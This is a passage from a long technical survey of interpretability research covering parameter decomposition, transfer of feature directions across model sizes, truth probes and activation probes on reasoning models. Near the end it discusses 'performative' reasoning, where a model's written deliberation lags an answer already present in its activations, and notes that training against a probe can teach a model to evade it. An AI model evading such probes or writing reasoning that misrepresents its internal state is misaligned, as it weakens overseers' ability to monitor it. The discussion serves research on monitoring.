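1. For each input, a small trained network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1.
3. Run the network with the resulting weights and compare its output with the original output.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions to lower the loss.

With $r_c$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the masked weights and the loss are

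$$W' = \sum_c \big[g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c\big]\,U_c V_c^\top$$

$$L = \Big\lVert W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x|W'),\, f(x|W)\big) + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p}$$

up to a constant in front of the first term. It makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The middle term, where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, penalises any damage from the random removal, and the last one charges for importance. The full loss also includes a version of the middle term, with weight $\beta_2$, that masks one layer at a time. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always stays fully on. One with $g_c = 0$ may be anywhere between off and on, and the output should stay the same.

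The randomness guards against a mistake similar to one Makelov and colleagues found in DAS. Suppose two pieces add 1 and −1 to the output. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removed all the unimportant pieces together could misclassify both as unimportant. Random masks will reveal that removing only one changes the output by 1.

### Toy networks with known parts

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on models where they mostly knew what it should find. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, each column of the weight matrix belongs to one feature and matters only when that feature is active. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used five, one per column, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The five had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true directions, and their lengths were right to within 1%, whereas the older method had made them about 10% too short.

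They then inserted a matrix into the middle of this network that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A dictionary trained on this step could keep lowering its loss by learning more and more specialised latents. SPD found two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to the matrix.

A harder case was a network that computes 100 functions, each of the form $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, with only 50 neurons. Each function has to use several neurons and share them with others. SPD split the weights going into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function. It split the outgoing weights into 50 subcomponents, which count as a single part because they are almost always needed together. The older method had split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, one per function, and its developers had accepted that result.

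Bushnaq and colleagues now think the older answer was wrong. But they hadn't known beforehand what the outgoing weights should look like, and SPD also splits them into about 100 parts if $\beta_3$ is too high. The output errors rose too, which was a warning sign, but two methods still disagreed about the parts of a network with one hidden layer, and the setting of a penalty could change the result. In a language model, nobody can check that setting against a known answer.

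### A decomposed language model

Other researchers later applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version of the method, VPD, adds two terms to the loss. The first puts an extra penalty on subcomponents that are active often, to break up those that do several jobs. The second uses adversarial masks in addition to the random ones. Gradient ascent searches for the partial removal of unimportant subcomponents that most damages the output, and training then reduces that damage.

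VPD was given 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000, of which 205 were active on an average token. When the number available varied over an eightfold range, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they were given. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, because extra copies of a subcomponent would switch partly on under the masks and make the output too large.

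How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are turned on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself performed as well as the pieces do.

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant ones randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
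| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare this favourably with the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced only one layer. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, and the two percentages may not be comparable. In the table, a loss 4.8% above the original corresponds to about a quarter of the training compute, so the 2.9% rise for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the neuron results may matter more than its size suggests.

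VPD reconstructed the model better than transcoders for a given number of active pieces when each method used its standard loss, but this advantage disappeared when both used matching objectives. In the interpretability test, a language model had to pick out the one example in a set on which a piece was not active. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided that importance values below 0.1 counted as inactive.

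Its clearest advantage is in attention layers. In one layer, one subcomponent is active on "it" and another on forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing that pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour in several heads at once, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts words for emotions.

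The hostile masks show that the decomposition is far from complete. After 20 steps of gradient ascent, the altered model's output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities. The difference grew to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces clearly matter. The researchers argue that total resistance to such attacks isn't desirable, but they have no principled way to choose where to stop.

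The number of parameters to train is less of an obstacle than it was. With the older method, splitting this model into 10,000 parts would have taken 280 billion parameters, because each part is a copy of all 28 million weights outside the vocabulary tables. VPD's 38,912 subcomponents take between 60 and 149 million, depending on how they are spread over the matrices, which is two to five times the number of weights they describe. The network that predicts importance adds more. Qwen3-32B, whose neurons Cammarata audited without training anything, has almost 500 times as many parameters as the model VPD decomposed.

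## What changes as networks grow

The language model that VPD decomposed is tiny by current standards, so how much the result matters depends on what carries over to larger models. The feature direction may work in a large network once it is translated into that network's coordinates. The search method may work there, even if it finds different directions. Or the large network may solve the task the same way as the small one, so that the conclusion still holds. One of these can carry over without the others. For instance, Marks and Tegmark's probing method worked on several sizes of LLaMA-2, but the arrangement of true and false statements that it revealed changed with size.

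### Translating a direction

A direction from Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, and an activation vector in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so nobody can simply add one to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a small model $A$ and a larger model $B$ and used gradient descent to fit a map in each direction:

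$$h_B \approx P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad h_A \approx P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$$

The loss, which uses no labels or concepts, is the squared error of both maps plus a penalty if sending a vector through one map and back through the other doesn't return the original.

As a first test, researchers ran the early layers of one model, mapped the resulting activations into a second model, and ran that model's remaining layers. They tried pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma families, with either the smaller or the larger model first. The hybrid never predicted text better than the smaller model alone. With Gemma-2-2B feeding into Gemma-2-9B, it did much worse (a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model and 2.36 for the large one).

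The maps also turn a dictionary for the small model into one for the large model. One map converts the large model's activation vector to the small model's dimensions, the small model's encoder computes the latents, and each decoder direction $d_i$ becomes $P_\uparrow d_i$. In Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%, partly because the transferred dictionary can read and write only 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions. Still, on the Pythia pair, an SAE initialized from the transferred dictionary explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than one initialized randomly.

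Steering directions gave the most uneven results. Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activations on English text from the average on text in another language, and used the resulting direction to make Gemma answer in that language. The table shows the share of 163 prompts for which this worked in the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Language | Direction from the 9B model itself (%) | Direction mapped from the 2B model (%) |
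|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Slovak | 40 | 1 |
| French | 9 | 69 |

Directions for languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. Oddly, the borrowed direction worked far better than the large model's own for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The large model evidently can be steered into French, so the direction computed from its own activations was probably flawed. The second column is therefore an unreliable standard for judging the third.

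*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same kind of mapping for steering large models with directions from small ones, but adds the constant $b_\uparrow$ to the mapped direction. This is hard to justify because a steering direction is the difference between two activation vectors, and subtracting one mapped vector from the other cancels the constant.

A direction used for reading needs a different translation from one used for steering. Suppose a probe $w_A$ reads a property in model $A$. To read it in $B$, map $B$'s vector down first:

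$$w_A \cdot (P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) = (P_\downarrow^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe for $B$ is therefore $P_\downarrow^\top w_A$, and a steering direction $v_A$ becomes $P_\uparrow v_A$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to three models from different families. This compares probing and steering side by side, but it doesn't compare model sizes, since all three models have 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, mapped probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Mapped steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

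The target models' own probes scored close to perfect, which makes the mapped probes look better than they are. On a scale without that ceiling, the mapped probes kept 65–79%, which was still more than the steering directions kept in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than the neutral text they were trained on, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

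### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

The widest gap in size so far is in a study of reasoning models, which write out a solution before answering and often stop to check it. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained two networks for Qwen3-1.7B, one that describes an activation vector in words and one that turns a description back into a vector. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt about its work, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted an ordinary next step, then averaged the changes in the rebuilt vectors to get a single direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's solutions.

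Vitenko then mapped this direction into three larger Qwen3 models. The middle columns cover 400 ordinary maths problems, and the last column covers 128 competition problems.

| Model | Strength of the push | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change, competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2 | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
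| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the solutions 3.5–7.2% longer, so the maps alone don't explain the reduction in length. In the 8B and 30B models, the transferred direction shortened solutions more than a difference of means computed from their own activations. The percentages in the third column are similar partly because Vitenko chose the strength for each model that came closest to the small model's reduction on practice problems, among strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly. The results are therefore evidence that the direction can shorten solutions at every size, but not that its natural strength is the same across sizes.

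The networks that describe activations in words transferred less well than the direction. When applied through the maps to the 8B and 30B models, they preserved 33% and 39% of the variance, compared with 63% on the 1.7B model. Vitenko also looked at places where the small and large models were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions reflected this difference only weakly and mostly described the shared text. A tool taken from a small model may therefore be least informative about what is new in the large one.

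### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

By 2023, most circuit studies had used models about the size of GPT-2 Small. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used the same techniques to study how Chinchilla-70B picks the letter of the right answer in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. Researchers couldn't have studied this ability in the 7-billion-parameter version, which chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. When scored on the text of the answers instead, the smaller model reached 32%, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter.

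Three techniques worked at this size:

- Logit attribution uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can compute how much each attention head or MLP contributes directly to the score of each letter.
- Attention patterns show which tokens a head draws on. Several heads attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer.
- Activation patching is an interchange intervention on single components, with another question as the source.

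Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the other question. Some results remained unexplained. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

It was harder to determine what the heads represent. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough for the heads to distinguish A, B, C and D. Four group averages always fit into three dimensions once their overall mean is subtracted, so this number isn't surprising. They guessed that the subspace represented "the nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the subspace recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute. So part of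 what the subspace represented was specific to the familiar letters.

They found the subspace with singular value decomposition, which identifies the main directions of variation. They preferred this to DAS because it is less likely to overfit to the hypothesis, though it is more likely to miss a subspace that matters. The explanation was only partial, but this can't be attributed to the model's size because there was no small model with the same ability to compare it with. Size is also no longer much of a barrier to patching, as Prakash and colleagues showed with a model of 405 billion parameters.

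### The same mechanism in another network

Two networks can differ internally even when they have the same size and training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott compared nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The paper lists five ways mechanisms in two networks might correspond: function, position, when they form in training, how they connect to other parts, and geometry. Trott measured position and timing for attention heads that attend to the previous token.

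These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at every model size, though in larger models they formed slightly earlier and faster and became more selective. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their position was much less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

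The finding that heads attending to the previous token form early in training is therefore more likely to generalize than the finding that they appear in layer 3. But attending to the previous token is about the simplest useful thing a head can do, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested whether mechanisms are spread over more attention heads in larger models. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), recalling facts, and induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, until 80% of the performance was gone.

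| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts known to all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. (The smallest Pythia couldn't do the induction task to begin with, and the paper's text gives eight, not one, for facts in the smallest Qwen model.) Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to the design of attention. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what it attends to and what it copies. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share keys and values, so removing one shared part disrupts the whole group.

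This also makes the counts hard to compare. If six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B each disable six heads, they affect 36 heads, more than the 22 in the Pythia model of similar size. Counting the shared heads can't explain a gap as large as 1 against 93, but the position of the critical head might. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for facts is in the first layer, where damage could break the model's basic processing of text. A task would then fail whether or not its own mechanism was concentrated in one place. Removing a randomly chosen head from a middle layer did no harm on IOI, but that doesn't test the effect of damage to the first layer.

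The sample is six models from two families, which also differ in training data, tokenizers, training recipes and, for the factual questions, prompt format. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. The results are decent evidence that mechanisms don't have to spread out as models grow to 7 billion parameters, but weak evidence that attention design is the reason.

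### More room and more features

Size also changes the space that feature directions lie in. Take two random directions of length one, $u$ and $v$, in $d$ dimensions, and turn the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one. The overlap $u \cdot v$ is then just the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{typical overlap} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

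If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error in reading a feature is about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap of two directions | Error with 20 other features active | Closest of a million random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest lookalike. In a wide network, a direction that closely resembles a feature is very unlikely to do so by chance if nobody used labels or a loss to search for it.

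Width helps only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. With 1,280 other features active in 4,096 dimensions, the error is back at 0.56. Larger models probably do represent more features. Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use this geometry to explain why larger language models predict text better. The starting point is a limit on how well even carefully arranged directions can avoid each other. Among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, where $n$ is larger than $d$, the largest overlap is at least

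$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}}$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. An arrangement in which every pair has exactly this overlap can contain at most $d(d+1)/2$ vectors, or about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. Many more fit if some overlaps may be larger.

They then trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others. By changing how strongly training shrinks the weights, they controlled how many features the network represented. When it represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, the loss came from the features it left out, so how much extra width helped depended on how common those features were. When it represented all of them in superposition, the loss came from the squared overlaps between feature directions and fell roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the width, for a wide range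 of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues tested this on real models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the vector that the model uses to score that token as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/d$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the prediction.

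The agreement on loss is stronger evidence than the agreement on overlaps, because random vectors would also have squared overlaps of $1/d$. But the models' depth grew along with their width, so width may not be the only cause of the fall in loss. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

The bigger gap for someone searching for directions is that the theory doesn't predict how many new features a wider model will have, or whether people will be able to name them. Tokens are a fixed list, and the toy experiments also kept the number of features fixed while the width changed. The theory does give a reason to expect a feature already present in a small model to be cleaner in a wider one.

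### Which obstacles are a matter of compute

Mapping a direction takes little computation. For the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues estimate that training the map takes about 1% of the computation needed to train a dictionary of 32,000 latents, once the activations are stored. Training dictionaries for every layer of a very large model takes far more, but a laboratory can estimate the amount in advance and decide whether to proceed. Lieberum and colleagues were limited by their own time, since they sorted the heads by hand. Computation is increasingly the limit for this kind of work too, now that AI agents can write and test descriptions of neurons.

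More compute doesn't help when the small model lacks the ability being studied, as with Chinchilla's multiple-choice letters, because there is then no direction to translate and no small-scale explanation to check. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. The gap would be widest for abilities that small models lack.

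More compute also doesn't establish what a direction means. DAS had more room to exceed the effect of whole-state patching in larger models, and the proof that CCS can settle on any yes-or-no property holds at every size. In Chinchilla, more questions labelled A to D would have kept confirming the "nth item" explanation, and the researchers found its limits only because they thought of changing the letters.

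## Directions and multi-step reasoning

A model needs one step to recall that Paris is in France, and the result is still available at the end of the sentence. To check that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, it has to compute 52 and 4, keep both until it divides one by the other, and compare the result with 13. Each intermediate result may exist at only a few layers and tokens, so a direction fitted at one layer and one token can be accurate and still capture only part of the computation. Alpaca's price task was easier in this respect because it needed only two comparisons between numbers already in the prompt.

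### From one fact to three operations

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how well truth probes work as the number of reasoning steps grows. They used nine sets of true and false statements and four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a logistic probe on the activation vector at the last token. The last column of the table is for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

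| Task | Example | Layers where truth became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| Count among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late |
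| Two counts among six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late |
| One, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |

A probe's high score in an early layer can be misleading. Probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they mislabelled nearly all negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had explained such failures by proposing two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, the layer they had studied, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Their two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be an intermediate stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

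Poulis and colleagues then tested each probe on the other tasks. At layer 25, a probe for single facts also worked on negations and pairs of facts, but not on counts among five cities. Training on the harder task of counts among two cities didn't fix this. That probe had an AUC of 0.57 on counts among five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on counts among five. Transfer failed starting at three cities. With two, the model can check both facts without counting.

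Arithmetic probes also failed as the number of steps grew. A probe trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three. The direction transferred better from arithmetic to factual recall, with a probe trained on single operations averaging 0.96 on the three tasks that only require recalling facts.

Instructions changed the directions too. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the directions for recalled facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. A nonsense sentence in place of the question also moved the directions, though less. Only real instructions improved transfer from arithmetic to recalled facts. With them, probes trained on two operations averaged 0.96 on recalled facts. The instructions didn't help with the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mostly in probes trained on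 counting.

Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer the questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't do three operations without writing out the steps, there is no correct result for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, and the probes used only the last token. The results are good evidence that a truth direction learned from simple facts is a poor way to check longer calculations, but they don't show whether the models represent the truth of those calculations in some other way.

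### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, by way of Texas, or it can use a memorised association. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a map of how latents influence each other and the output on one prompt:

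1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. The one for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers.
2. Run the prompt, copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Estimate how strongly each active latent drives later latents and the output.
4. Discard the weak connections and group latents with related meanings by hand.

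In the resulting graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. The Texas latents combined with latents for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The model also used a shortcut.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

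This swap is close to an interchange intervention on an intermediate variable, but the researchers didn't have to write down the algorithm first or train the latents to produce "Sacramento". They did set the steering strength by hand, and some replacements from outside the United States needed stronger steering. The swap shows that the Texas latents can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on them instead of the shortcut. Steering the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the same task in Llama 3.1 8B also changes that model's answer.

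Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it also can't explain why an attention head moved information from one token to another.

An intermediate result can be local to a single token, as when Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the final word, but doing the same at any other token had no effect. A search at the wrong token would probably have missed the planned words. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the dictionary lacks some of the latents.

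### Reasoning, or the words that go with it

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long solutions that include some intermediate results in the text. Written reasoning also contains words such as "wait", "but" and "let's" much more often than other text does, so a latent that detects those words can be mistaken for one that detects reasoning.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for SAE latents that respond to vocabulary typical of reasoning. Steering along these latents made models reason for longer and sound more confident, but a latent that merely promotes the word "wait" could have the same effect. Other researchers compared activations on written reasoning with those on direct answers. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* uses an SAE to discover directions for reasoning behaviours without first defining those behaviours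 by words.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose latents by total activity. They trained one SAE on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 while it wrote out its reasoning and another while it answered directly. Suppressing the three most active latents during reasoning damaged the formatting of formulas and final answers. Suppressing one of them also made the model write longer, more repetitive text with more remarks about its own thinking.

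They conclude that reasoning and formatting are tightly coupled. That seems too strong, because the most active latents may support writing mathematical text in general, so damage to formatting is weak evidence about reasoning. They also report that activity is concentrated in fewer latents when the model reasons in writing, but the two SAEs had different batch sizes and training lengths, which could explain part of the difference.

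Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason why sparsity might favour the words. Suppose an activation vector on reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread over many other directions. If the directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ replaces a coordinate of size $x$ with

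$$\max(x - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a cue of size 1 keeps a value of 0.8. A remainder that also has length 1, but consists of 100 coordinates of 0.1 each, becomes zero because every coordinate is below the threshold of 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove that the share recovered from the remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

The example assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If they shared another, a dictionary could learn it. An SAE could miss reasoning in this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

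For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect.

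A language model searched for counterexamples for 248 latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens, with up to ten rounds per latent. It wrote text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning until the latent barely activated. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The result of zero out of 248 is striking, but the standard was very strict, because a determined search could find a few exceptions even for a useful latent. Ma and colleagues also cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for multi-step arguments. They limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing activations, and acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents. In their steering test, strengthening two of the three latents lowered the model's score on graduate-level science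 questions from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%, but this adds little evidence because steering at twice a latent's normal maximum may simply damage the model.

### Probes that combine many tokens

A more limited aim is to find out whether a model has already settled on an answer while it is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this at Goodfire on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Their probes predict which of four options the model will eventually choose. Linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing at every layer and position. Attention probes, which learn which tokens to use as well as what to read from them, succeeded. In the usual form, the score for option $c$ is

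$$s_c = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w_c \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot h_u}}$$

The direction $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $w_c$ measures the evidence for option $c$. The method still relies on directions, but the researcher no longer has to guess which token holds the answer.

They compared the probes with two other methods. One cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The other used a second language model to read the text so far and say which answer, if any, the first model had committed to. Reasoning counts as performative when the model's activations show a confident answer that hasn't yet appeared in its text. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on.

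| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means the two rose together. On one recall question, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the start, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On another, about Python 3, the model first favoured the Python 2 answer, then wrote that Python 3 differs, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

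The probe could also predict the final answer earlier in larger models. For the 671-billion-parameter model, it was accurate almost from the beginning on recall questions. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, it started near chance and improved mainly in the second half. Results were similar across the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models probably know more of the answers outright, so this trend may reflect how easy the questions are for them more than how honest they are.

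Backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as common in answers where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045), so these passages often reflect real uncertainty. However, their timing didn't consistently match changes in the probe's output. On the recall questions, stopping the model once the probe was confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

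Boppana and colleagues show that reading the text alone can miss an answer already present in the activations. But their results don't establish the pretence that "performative" suggests. A model that is 90% sure may still be checking its answer, and the text reader was bound to lag behind the probe because it could abstain when the text was inconclusive.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to filter a model's training so that the model produces less performative reasoning. The measured rate of such reasoning fell from 0.267 to 0.076 on programming problems, but only from 0.527 to 0.468 on tool use. Training against a probe can also teach a model to evade it, so lower rates are more convincing when a separate method confirms them. The final model solved about 24 of 131 programming problems on its first attempt, compared with 28 after ordinary training, a difference too small to interpret.

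### Dictionaries for longer stretches of text

Attention probes need labels for the answer. To search without labels, researchers have trained SAEs on units longer than a token. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* uses single reasoning steps. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, average the residual stream over a whole user or assistant turn and train an SAE to reconstruct the average. If 50 latents are active at a time, a 300-token turn produces 15,000 activations to interpret with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged SAE.

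The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and wrongly answered 95. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, but the top latent in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the turn-averaged latents as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using those latents and 95% of the time using ordinary latents, which often reveal specific words.

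The work is preliminary, and averaging loses information. A feature active on 3 of 300 tokens contributes only 1% of its strength to the average. The average also discards the order of the tokens, except where the individual vectors encode it. The method is better suited to questions such as whether the model made a mistake than to finding the step where it occurred.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages over shorter chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One version trains the SAE to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk instead of reconstructing its own, which should favour the subject of a passage over its wording. In the version that reconstructs its own chunk, 34.8% of a random sample of latents were for high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE.

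This version also did much better on the problem Ma and colleagues had raised. A model can backtrack without writing "wait", for example by proposing to go back and try another route. When the researchers removed cue words like "wait", the chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the backtracking, while ordinary SAEs detected less than 5%. This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can respond to a reasoning behaviour rather than to the words that usually accompany it. Detecting that a model has changed its plan is still easier than recovering the intermediate results that caused the change.

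### Describing activations in words

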